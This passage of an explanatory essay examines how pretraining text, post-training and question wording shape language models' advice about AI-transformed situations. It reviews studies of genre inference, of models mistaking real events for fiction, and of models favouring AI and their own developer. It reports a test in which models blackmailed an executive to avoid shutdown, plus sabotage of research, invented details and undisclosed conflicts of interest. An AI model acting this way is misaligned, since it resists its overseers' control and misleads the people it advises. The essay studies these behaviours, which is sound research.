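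That number shouldn't be taken literally, because the derivation assumes the model learns from all the data together. Developers train in stages, and late text can have far more influence than its volume suggests. Tice and colleagues saw this when they added documents only at the end of training.

In one experiment, Ji and colleagues saved copies of a model at three points during fine-tuning, then trained later copies on the answers of earlier ones and the reverse. Training later copies on earlier answers produced a lower training error in all 27 comparisons, though some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. In another experiment, they trained two models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer but deteriorated faster and ended up less safe. The initial drop in safety was also steeper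 in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

The second experiment is weaker evidence for a pull back to pretraining than it may appear. Training on unsafe answers makes a model unsafe whatever it learned before, so that effect is hard to separate from a pull back to pretraining. Further training on neutral text would be a cleaner test.

An assistant's adjustable numbers normally stay fixed while the governor talks to it, so elasticity also doesn't make it drift back by itself. It could drift back if a contractor fine-tuned it on the province's own files. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which builds on the same theory, suggests that the risk is greatest with examples whose answers differ sharply from what the aligned model would have said.

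### Does the corpus still matter?

In *The Storyteller in the Model*, Rigby, Saremi and colleagues (2026) argue that models inherit heroes, villains and rising tension from human writing, and that these patterns grow stronger in long conversations. They review other people's results and run no tests of their own. They also raise a serious objection to their thesis, which is that training on human judgments changes a model so much, and in some cases so often, that nobody can safely attribute the finished assistant's habits to the stories in its corpus.

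Rigby and colleagues had partly answered this earlier, when discussing a study in which models played virtuous characters well and villains badly. The study attributes the difference mainly to safety training. They reply that safety training is also a product of human writing, where good characters outnumber bad ones. But this makes the thesis very hard to test, because the corpus then explains both a model that behaves like a villain and one that can't.

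They do name results that would count against them, such as heroes and villains becoming no more common as a conversation gets longer. If heroes and villains did become more common, that wouldn't settle the matter, because judges who prefer engaging replies could also teach a model to build tension. To settle it, researchers would have to repeat the conversations with copies of the model from before and after each stage of post-training.

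Nobody can predict an assistant's advice from its pretraining corpus alone, because post-training can change that advice. A few example answers can change its stance on immigration, and judgments about unrelated questions can change which sauces it favors. But the evidence doesn't show that post-training makes the corpus irrelevant. Tulu's base model already associated Firefox with advice, and Tice and colleagues found that the effects of different pretraining text persisted after identical post-training.

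The reward models that score an assistant's answers in post-training are also built on pretrained models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma and traces differences in their value biases to those pretrained models. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models and kept the source and amount of preference data the same. A genre could therefore influence the governor's assistant twice, first through its own pretraining and again through the reward model that scored its answers.

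Judges can check advice about a medicine against records of what happened to patients, but nobody has such records for a province transformed by AI. When they assess advice to that province's governor, they can check the arithmetic and the law, but beyond that they may reward whatever sounds most sensible to them. If laboratories use judges with similar tastes, the governor could get the same recommendation from three companies' assistants and mistake it for three independent opinions.

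## How a question can make a model treat a case as a story

A model draws on what it learned in training, and the wording of a question affects which part of that learning it uses. Most readers expect a story when they see "The last clerk left the ministry at dusk" and a report when they see "Receipts by quarter, in millions." A language model has to make a similar implicit guess, called genre inference, about what kind of text it is continuing in order to predict what comes next.

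The idea builds on research into how models pick up a task from a prompt alone. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argue that a model has to infer a hidden "concept" behind a whole document to continue it coherently, and that it does the same with the examples in a prompt. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats a model's output in general as inference over such concepts, which the model learned in pretraining and the prompt calls up. If the concepts are genres, the probability of an answer is

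$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_g P(g \mid q)\,P(a \mid g, q)$$

Here *q* is the question, *a* is an answer and *g* is a genre. *P(g | q)* is the probability that the question belongs to a text of that genre, and *P(a | g, q)* is the probability of the answer in such a text. Bayes' rule gives the genre probabilities:

$$P(g \mid q) = \frac{P(q \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_h P(q \mid h)\,P(h)}$$

A genre therefore gains weight if it is common in the training text, or if questions like this one are common within it.

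The table applies this to the governor. All the inputs are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones.

| | Fiction | Forecasts and advocacy | Other non-fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all texts | 10% | 5% | 85% |
| Texts per million that describe her situation | 100 | 40 | 0.1 |
| Share × frequency | 10 | 2 | 0.085 |
| Probability, given her situation | 82.7% | 16.5% | 0.7% |
| Probability, given her situation and the advice format | 10% | 2% | 88% |

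Only a tenth of this collection is fiction, but her situation is a thousand times as common in the fiction as in the non-fiction. Given only that a text describes a province whose clerical work has vanished in a year, the model should predict that the text is fiction.

She also mentions a budget deadline, describes an offer from a supplier and asks what to do. Suppose this format is 1,000 times as likely in other non-fiction as in fiction or forecasts. The 0.085 for other non-fiction then becomes 85, the total becomes 97, and other non-fiction's share rises to 88%. Post-training probably raises that share further, since it consists largely of helpful replies to requests.

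The formula assumes that the model averages over genres. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) raises the possibility that a model instead picks the single most probable concept and ignores the rest. The difference matters when two genres are about equally probable. If the governor's wording made the advice format only 100 times as likely in other non-fiction, fiction would lead by 49% to 41%. At 140 times, other non-fiction would lead by 50% to 42%. A model that averages would hardly change its answers between these two wordings, but one that picks a single genre would switch from a story to a memo.

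### A memo can still contain a plot

The 88% probability of non-fiction is less reassuring than it sounds, because it mostly concerns the form of the reply. The model has learned from a huge number of memos how to set out options, costs and a recommendation, but hardly any of those memos cover what happens to a province after AI takes over its offices. In the example, only about one in 142 of the texts that describe her situation belongs to other non-fiction. Even those texts can only be analyses or textbook exercises, since no real case exists.

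Asking for advice makes the model more likely to write a memo, but the memo's predictions still have to come from the same material. The term *P(a | g, q)* in the formula covers those predictions. What a model learns from one kind of document can appear in another. Slocum and colleagues found that false claims from invented textbooks and news articles turned up in answers about bakery maintenance. So the governor might get a memo with a layout learned from public administration and a timetable learned from a scenario. Under "Risks", she might read that the firm's systems will be able to run her treasury within eighteen months and that she should secure a way to shut them down before then.

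A model can also fill the gap with content from ordinary budget papers and so fall back on the ordinary-times default. The formula doesn't determine which of these happens. But it does show why a sober tone is poor evidence of sober sources, and why anyone checking the advice should ask what supports each of its predictions about AI.

### Text that claims to come from the future

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) supposes that a language model is a predictor that observes the world only through text, and compares the process that collects its training data to a camera. A prompt shows the predictor that certain words have appeared in front of the camera, and the predictor has to infer what kind of world would produce them. On this view, when the governor tells the model that her province has lost its clerical jobs, the model receives only a message making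 that claim, which a novelist could also have written.

They wanted to get useful safety research out of such a predictor, perhaps by asking it to predict what researchers will publish in 2050. They suspected that models would instead predict an article written today that pretends to come from 2050. In an informal test, they showed a GPT-3.5 model excerpts from newspaper articles and asked whether they were authentic. The model often accepted an article with an earlier date but rejected the same article when it was dated after 2022, even when the text contained no obvious clue to the year.

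The pattern was erratic, though. The model might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100. It also missed obvious signs of forgery, such as snow in New York in July. Hubinger and colleagues said only that they "weakly believe" the model treated text about the future as fiction. They removed an earlier example in which a future date seemed to improve an answer, because further checks left them unsure that the effect was real.

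Naming a source had a clearer effect. When Hubinger and colleagues gave another GPT-3.5 model the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution exists. When they added that this was a technical report from ARC, an AI safety research group, the model wrote that the report presented a full solution. They say they couldn't tell whether this was the model's best attempt at one. The label had led the model to claim a solution, which is much easier than producing one.

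They also list ways a predictor could misread an unusual prompt. It might treat a textbook from the future as an April Fools' joke, or a video that breaks the laws of physics as an animated film. If the events described are unlikely enough, it might treat them as something made up to see what a model will write. The governor's message could be misread in all these ways, because what makes her case worth asking about also makes it improbable.

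*Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions* (Jermyn, 2022) describes two further problems. One is that a model may predict things that were common in its training data even when they don't fit the question. Asked about a history without the industrial revolution, it might still include aeroplanes, because they are common in its data. A model that recommends office jobs to the governor's former clerks would be making the same mistake.

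An improbable condition also makes strange explanations more probable. If someone asks a predictor for a world where a perfect solution to AI alignment appears next year, a deceptive AI that has faked the solution becomes a serious possibility, because the ordinary route is so unlikely too. Suppose a model assigns a one-in-10,000 chance to a firm automating a province's offices in a year by ordinary means, and a one-in-20,000 chance to a firm doing so as part of a hidden takeover. Once the governor reports that it has happened, the probability of a takeover is one third. A model that badly underestimates how fast ordinary firms can move can therefore assign a high probability to a scheming AI without mistaking her message for fiction.

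These arguments concern an idealised predictor, and most have not been tested in experiments. Hubinger and colleagues think that many post-trained assistants may still work like such a predictor, but they are unsure, particularly about those trained with human preferences as rewards.

### The blackmail test

Anthropic's researchers have used something close to genre inference to explain why Claude blackmailed an executive in a test. In 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in invented companies. In the best-known scenario, the model plays Alex, an AI that handles a company's email. Alex learns that an executive named Kyle is having an affair and will shut Alex down that afternoon. Other emails imply that staff have failed to change Kyle's mind and that nobody can reach the chief executive in time. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed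 Kyle in 96% of runs.

Kutasov and colleagues considered three causes. Claude's safety training might have accidentally rewarded the conduct, the conduct might have spread from training in other skills, or the safety training might have had a gap. They now think the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of that training was ordinary chat, whereas in the test the model acted on its own with access to tools. They suggest that where safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on its expectations from pretraining. Here, it would have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as it expected an AI in that story to act.

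The researchers tested parts of this account by changing the AI's name in a related scenario, where the model has a chance to sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less when the AI was named Claude than when it had a random name, though it still misbehaved often. The researchers take this as a sign that another name partly detaches the model from the character that safety training gave it. A related gap remained even in the later Claude Opus 4.5, which answered questions about values differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think.

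Next, the researchers tried to change the model's expectations. They asked a base model to write stories about a superintelligent AI that lives up to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the principles Claude should follow. The stories were clearly fictional and did not target blackmail or the other tests. The researchers then trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories, followed by ordinary chat examples. It showed significantly less misconduct than a model trained only on the chat examples.

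A larger collection had a stronger effect, cutting the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. It combined stories with documents about the constitution, written in the style of blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, so the fall can't be credited to the stories alone. In another comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to such documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories showed an AI staying calm and setting boundaries in difficult conversations. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether that emphasis matters or whether any stories about a kind, ethical AI would do.

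The most efficient training data was the advice on users' ethical dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over three tests. Training on about 30 million tokens of examples in which an AI resists a similar temptation lowered this only to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasoning lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of them lowered it to about 1%. Three million tokens of the advice also lowered it to about 1%, but only because Claude had rewritten the answers to fit the constitution better. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%.

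One of these conversations resembles the governor's. A cybersecurity architect for a power grid asks how much of the network its automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. Claude declines to name a figure, asks why an earlier automated response caused a blackout, and suggests different levels of approval for different risks. Training on many such answers could make a model more careful with the governor's question, but also less willing to tell her whether to sign.

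### What the experiments leave open

Kutasov and colleagues showed that the AI's name, stories, documents and advice all affect how a model behaves in these tests. They also write that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction, but this is an inference, because they didn't train a model without science fiction or trace the blackmail to particular texts. The new stories improved the model's conduct, but good examples could do that wherever the bad conduct came from. Tice and colleagues came closer to testing the source by removing text about AI from the training data, but their filter removed far more than fiction.

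The training gap could explain much of the result even if the model never treated the case as a story. Kutasov and colleagues found that adding descriptions of tools to the safety training made conduct in the tests improve faster, even though the tools were useless for the tasks. This suggests the model had learned to behave well in chat but hadn't generalized that behavior to other settings. The name effect also has a simpler explanation. If post-training had linked good conduct to the name Claude, any other name would weaken the link, whether or not the model treated the scene as fiction.

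A model might also treat the test as a puzzle. Google DeepMind's interpretability team read the reasoning that Gemini produced in three sets of tests, including a version of the Kyle scenario. Gemini behaved unethically less often than usual when its reasoning described the scene as a trap or a safety evaluation, and more often when it described a puzzle or a simulation. In one case, the reasoning listed the affair, the deadline and the unreachable chief executive, then gave blackmail as the "solution". The scenario lends itself to this reading because Anthropic had deliberately closed off the alternatives. The DeepMind team says its results don't show that the interpretation caused the behavior.

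One of Anthropic's results seems to contradict the story explanation. In a version where Claude first had to assess whether it was in a test, it misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test. If Claude blackmailed Kyle because it was playing along with an invented scene, it should have misbehaved more when it stated that it was in a test.

But a model can treat a case as a story in two ways. It may state in its reasoning that the scene is fictional and act accordingly, or it may continue the text as a story would continue, without saying so. Characters in thrillers believe their situation is real, so a model writing a thriller could well say the same of its own. Genre inference in the formula is of the second kind, and a model's remarks about whether it is being tested don't measure it. Anthropic's result therefore doesn't rule out the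 story explanation, but the explanation becomes harder to test.

All of this evidence concerns models' conduct, but Google DeepMind's four readings could apply to their advice too, though nobody has tested them on a question like the governor's. A model that took her message for a puzzle might look for a clever move that defeats the firm. If it took the message for a safety evaluation, it might praise human oversight and avoid a recommendation. If it suspected a trap, it might refuse to discuss the contract, and if it took the message for a simulation, it might make up details. In one DeepMind example, Gemini reasons that it can "just invent plausible dates since this is a simulation". Invented details are harmless in a game, but an invented budget figure could cost the province money.

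### When models take real events for fiction

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a true report as invented. In the best-documented cases, Google's Gemini models did this with reports of events that happened after their training data ended.

In November 2025, the day before Gemini 3 was released, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the model what year it was, and it accused him of trickery. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model's training data ended in 2024 and it had no internet access at first. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* adds that the model repeatedly dismissed his attempts to prove the date. Once it could search the web, it accepted that he was right and apologised.

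Other users found the same doubt in the model's reasoning about ordinary work. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a writer describes asking Gemini 3 to edit their non-fiction newsletter about AI. In its reasoning, the model called the newsletter "a purely fictional scenario", partly because it was convinced that GPT-5 did not exist, although OpenAI had already released it. In February 2026, *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* reported similar reasoning even when the model had search results. When asked who led the US Department of War, it reasoned that the news reports looked like "alternate reality or satire". When asked which language models were the most advanced, it classed GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 as speculation.

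The problem had already appeared in March 2025. *Time craziness from the past*, posted on Google's developer forum that month, described sending Gemini 2.5 a screenshot of a phone showing the date, which the model called hypothetical. A few days later, *Gemini 2.5 Time dysfunction continues* reported that the model gave the current date correctly as 3 April 2025, then complained that a document referred to the fires of January 2025 as a past event.

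These reports can't show how often the error occurs. Most come from individual users, all concern Gemini, and people are much more likely to post about a model that denies the date than about one that gets it right. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* found that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer, though after a lot of unnecessary reasoning. *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future* describes a worse result. A user asked a coding version of the model to help move a website to a new format, and it offered to add references, but the links it supplied did not exist. The ordinary Gemini website gave the same user several good, current links.

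Genre inference is one explanation. In a collection that ends in 2024, every account of life in 2026 is a forecast, a plan, a mistake or a story. The collection has no factual accounts of that year, compared with 0.1 per million in the governor's example. A model that relied on these counts alone would reject every true report from 2026, however detailed. To avoid this, it has to learn the more general fact that people will use it after its data end. One reader of *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* suggests another cause. Developers train models to resist messages that use false claims about their situation to try to take them over, and this training might also make them less likely to accept surprising truths.

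### Reporting a real AI-transformed situation

A real governor with this problem would face both sources of doubt, because her report would be recent and match a familiar plot. Some doubt is reasonable, since nearly everyone who currently describes such a province to a chatbot has made it up. A model that assumes so will nearly always be right, but it will be wrong about the first person to whom it really happens.

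Much of the advice would still be sound if the model mistook her case for a story. A one-fifth fall in income tax revenue leaves the same gap in a hypothetical budget as in a real one. The mistake would do harm where the advice depends on someone acting. A model exploring a thought experiment has little reason to ask whether the firm's offer expires on Friday, which official can legally sign, or how many people will miss a payment if the handover goes wrong. It may offer three imaginative futures when she needs a list of calls to make on Monday. She might not notice, because any doubt about whether the case is real may appear only in reasoning that she never opens.

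Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a predictor can better separate reality from fiction if it has more observations, such as reports from several reliable sources, and if its training text includes dates and web addresses. The governor can provide more observations by giving the date and attaching tax returns, the firm's written offer and independent news reports. In the worked example, three independent pieces of evidence, each ten times as likely in a factual text as in speculation, would have the same effect as the advice format. Three documents from her own office would count for less because they aren't independent, and someone who made up the province could make up its accounts too.

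Web search would help her less than it helped Karpathy. Many pages confirm what year it is, but if her province is the first of its kind, a search may return her own press release and several articles predicting that something like it would happen one day. She can tell the model to take her facts as given, but to predict what happens next, it would still have to rely on those articles and on the novels that inspired some of them.

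## What models recommend when AI is part of the question

A few studies have tested models' advice more directly, by asking for recommendations, estimates and forecasts on everyday questions where AI is one of many possible answers. They show whether models favor AI over the other answers.

### AI in the top-five lists

AI appeared in about three quarters of the top-five lists that Trabelsi and colleagues collected from models including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model answered 100 questions, which covered four subjects with five questions each, and each question was worded five ways. In one, the researchers asked for the "top 5 fields to study right now". The models had to return five items, strongest first, with no explanations. The researchers counted a list as including AI if any item contained a term from a fixed set, such as "machine learning", "prompt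 engineering" or "AI" itself.

In the lists that included AI, the average rank of the highest AI item was 1.23. The results varied a lot by subject.

| Subject | Lists that include AI | Average rank of the highest AI item |
|---|---|---|
| Start-ups | 99% | 1.02 |
| Study | 99% | 1.07 |
| Careers | 61% | 1.74 |
| Investment | 41% | 1.32 |

The choice of questions probably explains some of this variation. Two of the five start-up questions asked for software ideas, and an "AI-powered" bookkeeping program counts as AI. Two of the five investment questions asked about asset classes and portfolio strategies, where the usual answers include bonds and index funds. Results also varied by model, from 57% for IBM's Granite to 86% for Google's Gemma.

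Wording had a moderate effect. The robustness checks imply that AI appeared in about 69% of the lists for one of the five wordings and about 88% for another. All five asked for the best or most promising options at present. Trabelsi and colleagues list this as a limitation because an anonymous 2026 paper, *Where do LLMs learn to recommend AI?*, found that superlatives and words like "now" make models recommend AI more often. Someone who asked which careers had changed least in thirty years might get a very different list.

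Trabelsi and colleagues call this result prominence rather than bias. Bias would mean that AI appears more often than it should, and no authoritative list specifies how often it should appear. AI may well be the best field for a new company in 2026, so a model that always puts it first could be right. To look for bias, the researchers needed questions with known answers.

### Salaries and degrees

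Trabelsi and colleagues took one set of reference answers from records of H-1B visa applications, which American employers file to hire skilled foreign workers. Each application reports a prevailing wage, the usual pay for that kind of job in the area. The researchers matched 1,002 applications with AI job titles to 1,002 that had other titles but the same year, occupation code, state, industry and wage level. They gave the models the title and most of the other details, and asked for the salary.

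On average, the estimates were 11.0% too high for AI jobs and 3.5% too high for the other jobs, a difference of 7.5 percentage points. The difference was in the same direction for all 11 models, ranging from 4.6 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 18.9 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The two groups of jobs might still have differed in ways that the matching missed, so the researchers also ran a test in which only the title changed. They took 495 pairs of jobs and gave the models both titles with each set of details. The AI title raised the estimate by 10.2% on average. In the records, the AI jobs in these pairs paid only 2.7% more, so the models overstated the relative pay of the AI jobs by about 7% (1.102/1.027 ≈ 1.07). The researchers swapped whole titles, so they can't attribute the effect to the word "AI" alone.

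The benchmark can understate actual pay, because employers can pay more than the prevailing wage. If they often do so for machine-learning engineers, a model that correctly predicted those engineers' pay would look biased in this test. The job title still changed the estimates, but part of the change could reflect real pay that the records leave out.

College records don't have this problem. The models had to estimate how many degrees and certificates a programme awarded in a year, given its subject, the size and region of the institution, the previous year's total and a few other details. The researchers compared 304 annual records for AI programmes with 304 for neighbouring subjects such as computer science and cybersecurity. Because about a third of the records showed no awards at all, they added one to both numbers before taking the ratio:

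$$e = \log\left(\frac{1+\hat{y}}{1+y}\right)$$

Here *ŷ* is the estimate and *y* is the true number. If a programme awards 4 degrees and the model estimates 9, the ratio is 10/5, or 2. On this measure, the models overestimated AI programmes by 28% more than the others, with a 95% interval of 13% to 46%.

General enthusiasm for technology is a less likely explanation here, because both groups are computing subjects. But many AI programmes are new, and a model may reasonably guess too high when it has no earlier figure to work from. Among programmes with a record for the previous year, the excess fell to 15% and was only just statistically significant.

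A bias of this size would matter to the governor mainly in a close decision. Suppose an AI firm and a conventional contractor both offer to run the benefits office, and each would really save 40 million a year. If the "AI" label raises the estimate by 7%, the AI firm appears to save 2.8 million more and wins. The AI firm would still lose to a contractor that saves 50 million. The 7% figure comes from salaries, so a model might exaggerate savings by more, less or not at all.

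### Favouring AI and favouring its maker

Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that the bias began with training text that links AI to growth and innovation. Developers may then have strengthened it by instructing models to present themselves as AI assistants and by rewarding answers that sound ambitious. The researchers didn't test these explanations. They also cite a 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, which found that models' everyday advice favors exploration and growth over benevolence and connection. The models' enthusiasm for AI could therefore be part of a broader preference for growth.

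A model might also favour AI because the company that trained it sells AI. When Parikh asked models to recommend an AI assistant, Claude appeared in 92% of answers from Anthropic's models and 15% of those from other laboratories' models.

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, tested whether such preferences also affect forecasts about AI. In one test, the user shares a post in which Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models, argues that they will not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The user then asks how likely it is that any company will reach AGI with language models by 2035. The post names an AI company at the end, which should not affect the answer. The researchers tried six companies and three wordings, and collected 1,000 answers from each model for every combination.

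Claude Opus 4.7's average estimate was about 3.2 percentage points higher when the post named Anthropic than when it named another company. Opus 4.8 behaved similarly, and Opus 4.6 showed a much smaller difference. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 didn't favour OpenAI. Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimate was about 3.9 points lower when the post named Google, mostly because of one wording.

In another test, the user mentioned a possible investment in one of the companies, then asked how likely the "AI bubble" was to pop within five years. Opus 4.7's estimate was 6.5 points lower when the company was Anthropic. This result is harder to interpret, because someone who mentions an investment may want an answer about that company. When answering this question, Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely admitted that it had affected the number. In the AGI test, Claude mostly didn't mention the conflict.

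Betley and colleagues note that they developed most of their tests on Claude, so the comparison may be unfair to it. Their results also concern a preference for one company rather than for AI in general. The two preferences seem to be separate, since OpenAI's and Google's models also overestimated AI salaries by more than other salaries, though the two studies used different model versions. Both preferences could affect the governor. If the firm's software runs on Claude and she asks Claude about the contract, her assistant has a conflict of interest that it might not disclose.

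### Stated trust and actual bets

A 2025 study by Bojic, Seychell and Cabarkapa, cited by Trabelsi and colleagues, found that models expressed more positive attitudes to AGI than people did. But a favourable answer to a survey doesn't show that a model would recommend AI for a particular job.

In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) compared models' stated trust with their choices. They asked eight models in mid-2024 how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, from diagnosing a disease to recommending a film. Every model rated the human experts higher on average, by 5 to 31 points on a scale of 1 to 100.

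The same models had expressed more trust in people, but they usually bet on an algorithm over an expert in a later test on six of the tasks. Each model saw ten predictions by the expert, ten by the algorithm and the actual outcomes, and had to bet $100 on one of the two. One predictor was 90% accurate and the other 50%. Each was the more accurate one in half the trials, so a model that always chose the better predictor would have bet on the algorithm half the time. The models bet on it 70% of the time when the task was to predict students' performance. For heart disease, they bet on the algorithm in 53% of cases and on the cardiologist in 35%, with no preference in the rest.

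In January 2026, Bo and colleagues repeated both tests with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The average ratings of the algorithm and the human were now nearly equal, and the models rated the algorithm higher more often than chance would explain. They also bet on the better predictor much more often. The table shows the rates, calculated from the published regression results.

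| Models | When the human was better | When the algorithm was better |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, 2024 | 31% | 78% |
| Larger, 2024 | 68% | 97% |
| Smaller, 2026 | 93% | 98% |
| Larger, 2026 | 96% | Nearly 100% |

The remaining preference for algorithms in the 2026 bets was not quite statistically significant. Stated opinions had moved towards algorithms while the bets had become more accurate, so a finding about older models may not apply to the assistant someone uses today. Bo and colleagues suggest that newer training text may be more favourable to AI and that newer models may reason better, but they didn't test either explanation.

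The newer models mostly followed the track record when they had one. The governor has no record of how an AI-run benefits office performs after a change like hers, so the model's general attitude toward AI could influence its advice more. Her wording might matter too, since the 2024 models trusted an "expert algorithm" more than an "algorithm", and an "LLM agent" less, for the same task.

### One forecast from opposite histories

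A July 2026 blog experiment, Softcoded's *The Next Big Thing is Me*, tested whether background reading changes what models forecast. It gave six models a short book's worth of history that didn't mention AI, then asked what humanity's next great leap would be. One history covered successes such as vaccines, the printing press and electrification. Another covered disasters such as Chernobyl, thalidomide and leaded petrol, and a third mixed the two equally.

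According to Softcoded, most of the models forecast AI anyway. In nearly half of its answers, GPT predicted that AI agents would become general-purpose infrastructure for thinking. After reading about the successes, it compared AI to electrification and the internet, which also grew out of many small improvements. After reading about the disasters, it made the same forecast but compared AI to asbestos and leaded petrol, which also spread before people understood the harm they did. Gemini named AI in barely a fifth of its answers. It predicted cereals that make their own fertiliser from the air after reading about the successes, and plastics that break down on command after reading about the disasters.

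The quoted answers vary more than the post's main claim suggests. After reading about the disasters, Grok predicted the end of fossil fuels and Claude predicted a crisis of antibiotic resistance. Mistral switched between AGI, lab-grown food and recycling on nearly identical input. Trinity, a small model from Arcee, forecast an "intelligence explosion" after reading about the successes and a project to dim the sun after reading the mixed history. When it had read only about disasters, it forecast a treaty on AI, signed after a catastrophe. The post gives no model versions, number of runs or margins of error, and its explanations of the differences between models are guesses.

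AI may also be the right answer. Bayes' rule shows when a forecast should change. If *H* is the history that a model reads,

$$\frac{P(\text{AI} \mid H)}{P(\text{other} \mid H)} = \frac{P(H \mid \text{AI})}{P(H \mid \text{other})} \times \frac{P(\text{AI})}{P(\text{other})}$$

A blogger could choose pages about thalidomide whether or not the next great leap is AI, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the odds should barely change. The models had also probably learned most of these facts in training. Keeping the same forecast is therefore reasonable, and Gemini's willingness to change its forecast isn't clearly better.

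The changing reasons are harder to defend. GPT presented each history as support for its forecast, but it made the same forecast when given the opposite history. A reader who saw only one answer would think the evidence had mattered much more than it did. If the governor attached her accounts and the assistant quoted them in its recommendation, that wouldn't prove the accounts had influenced it.

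### Futures that models write

Longer texts contain more plot and character than a one-line forecast that names a technology. *ChatGPT, describe the future in 2050* (Lantta, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Turku, analysed 108 descriptions of the future that ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek produced in January 2025, 36 from each model. The prompts asked for possible, probable or preferable futures.

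Lantta was interested in religion and in secular beliefs that play a similar role. Lantta sorted the material into six themes, including secular humanism, spirituality centred on nature, and transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body. Secular and loosely spiritual themes were more prominent than traditional religion, and the word "religion" appeared only three times in the 108 descriptions. The futures the models described as probable differed clearly from those they described as preferable.

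Lantta concludes that the models lean towards the outlook of secular Western societies, most likely because of their training data. This bias could also make their practical advice worse. In many places, churches, mosques and temples feed people who have lost their jobs, and a plan for the dismissed clerks could overlook that help.

These themes can't show how often models write about rebellious machines or lone inventors. To measure that, researchers would have to record who builds the AI in each description, whether it has its own aims, who opposes it and how the conflict ends. They would also need to compare the descriptions with economists' forecasts, because a trope that is just as common in those forecasts did not necessarily come from novels. Even then, a model that writes a story when asked to describe 2050 may give sober advice about a budget.

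### How the findings fit the five sources

A promotional prior fits these results best of the five possible sources of advice. When the models recommended AI, they usually ranked it first, and they overestimated both the pay in AI jobs and the size of AI programmes. Stories about machines that turn on their makers give no reason to expect either overestimate.

The top-five lists are weaker evidence for a promotional prior than the numerical estimates, because a model that learned mostly from disaster films might also treat AI as the most important technology of the age. Questions like "Top 5 startup ideas right now" also resemble headlines from business magazines, where enthusiasm for AI is common. If genre inference works as described earlier, this wording may have prompted promotional text, and a question that sounded more like a thriller might get different answers. Trinity's intelligence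 explosion and its treaty after a catastrophe both read more like futurism than marketing.

The study recommendations could also come from the ordinary-times default. Advice to learn machine learning or prompt engineering assumes that employers will still pay people for those skills. That may be sensible for a student in 2026, but in the governor's province it could send dismissed clerks into other work that AI is about to take over. The recommendation would then be both promotional and out of date, and these experiments couldn't separate the two causes.

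The idea that models have no settled expectation has less support. AI appeared in more than two thirds of the lists under every wording, and the salary difference went in the same direction in every model. Mistral's scattered forecasts could reflect a weak prior, but that evidence is informal. The experiments provide little evidence about whether models reason from recorded history or economic theory, because the lists and estimates came without explanations. GPT drew historical comparisons in the blog experiment, but they seem to have had no effect on its forecast.

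None of these studies included questions about a place that AI had already transformed, so they don't show whether a model would still favour AI when AI had caused the user's problem, or when the user wanted to depend on it less. They also didn't test whether a model overestimates how fast an AI firm's systems will improve, or how much tax its profits will bring in.

They also don't rule out a story prior in such cases. A list of careers contains no powerful machine, deadline or company that controls a public service, so nothing in it would prompt a catastrophe plot. The governor's message contains all three, so a model that recommends AI to a student might still treat the governor's supplier as a villain.

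## Advice on crises and strategy where experience is thin

Nuclear crises, like AI-transformed situations, are something that people know mostly from theory and imagination. Several researchers have tested how models handle them.

### How far the nuclear parallel goes

No two nuclear powers have ever attacked each other with nuclear weapons. The United States used such weapons in 1945, but against a country that had none. People have had to imagine a nuclear war between two such powers, through planning scenarios, films such as *Dr. Strangelove*, and theories such as Herman Kahn's "escalation ladder" of 1965, whose 44 rungs lead up to all-out nuclear war. A model asked how a nuclear exchange would unfold has to rely on this material, much as it does on speculation about the governor's province.

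The parallel fails for crises that stopped short of war, because these left detailed records. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study of simulated nuclear crises, notes that President Kennedy's advisers talked through the Cuban Missile Crisis in 43 hours of recorded meetings, about 260,000 words. A model can learn from such records how leaders argued and why they held back. No province has narrowly avoided the governor's situation, so her assistant has no near misses to learn from either.

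Near misses are also a poor guide to the probability of nuclear war. Payne points out that we can observe only crises that ended without nuclear use, so restraint may be more fragile than it looks. If there had been twenty comparable crises, each with a 14% chance of ending in nuclear war, there would still have been about a 5% chance that all twenty ended without one.

### Simulated nations in 2024

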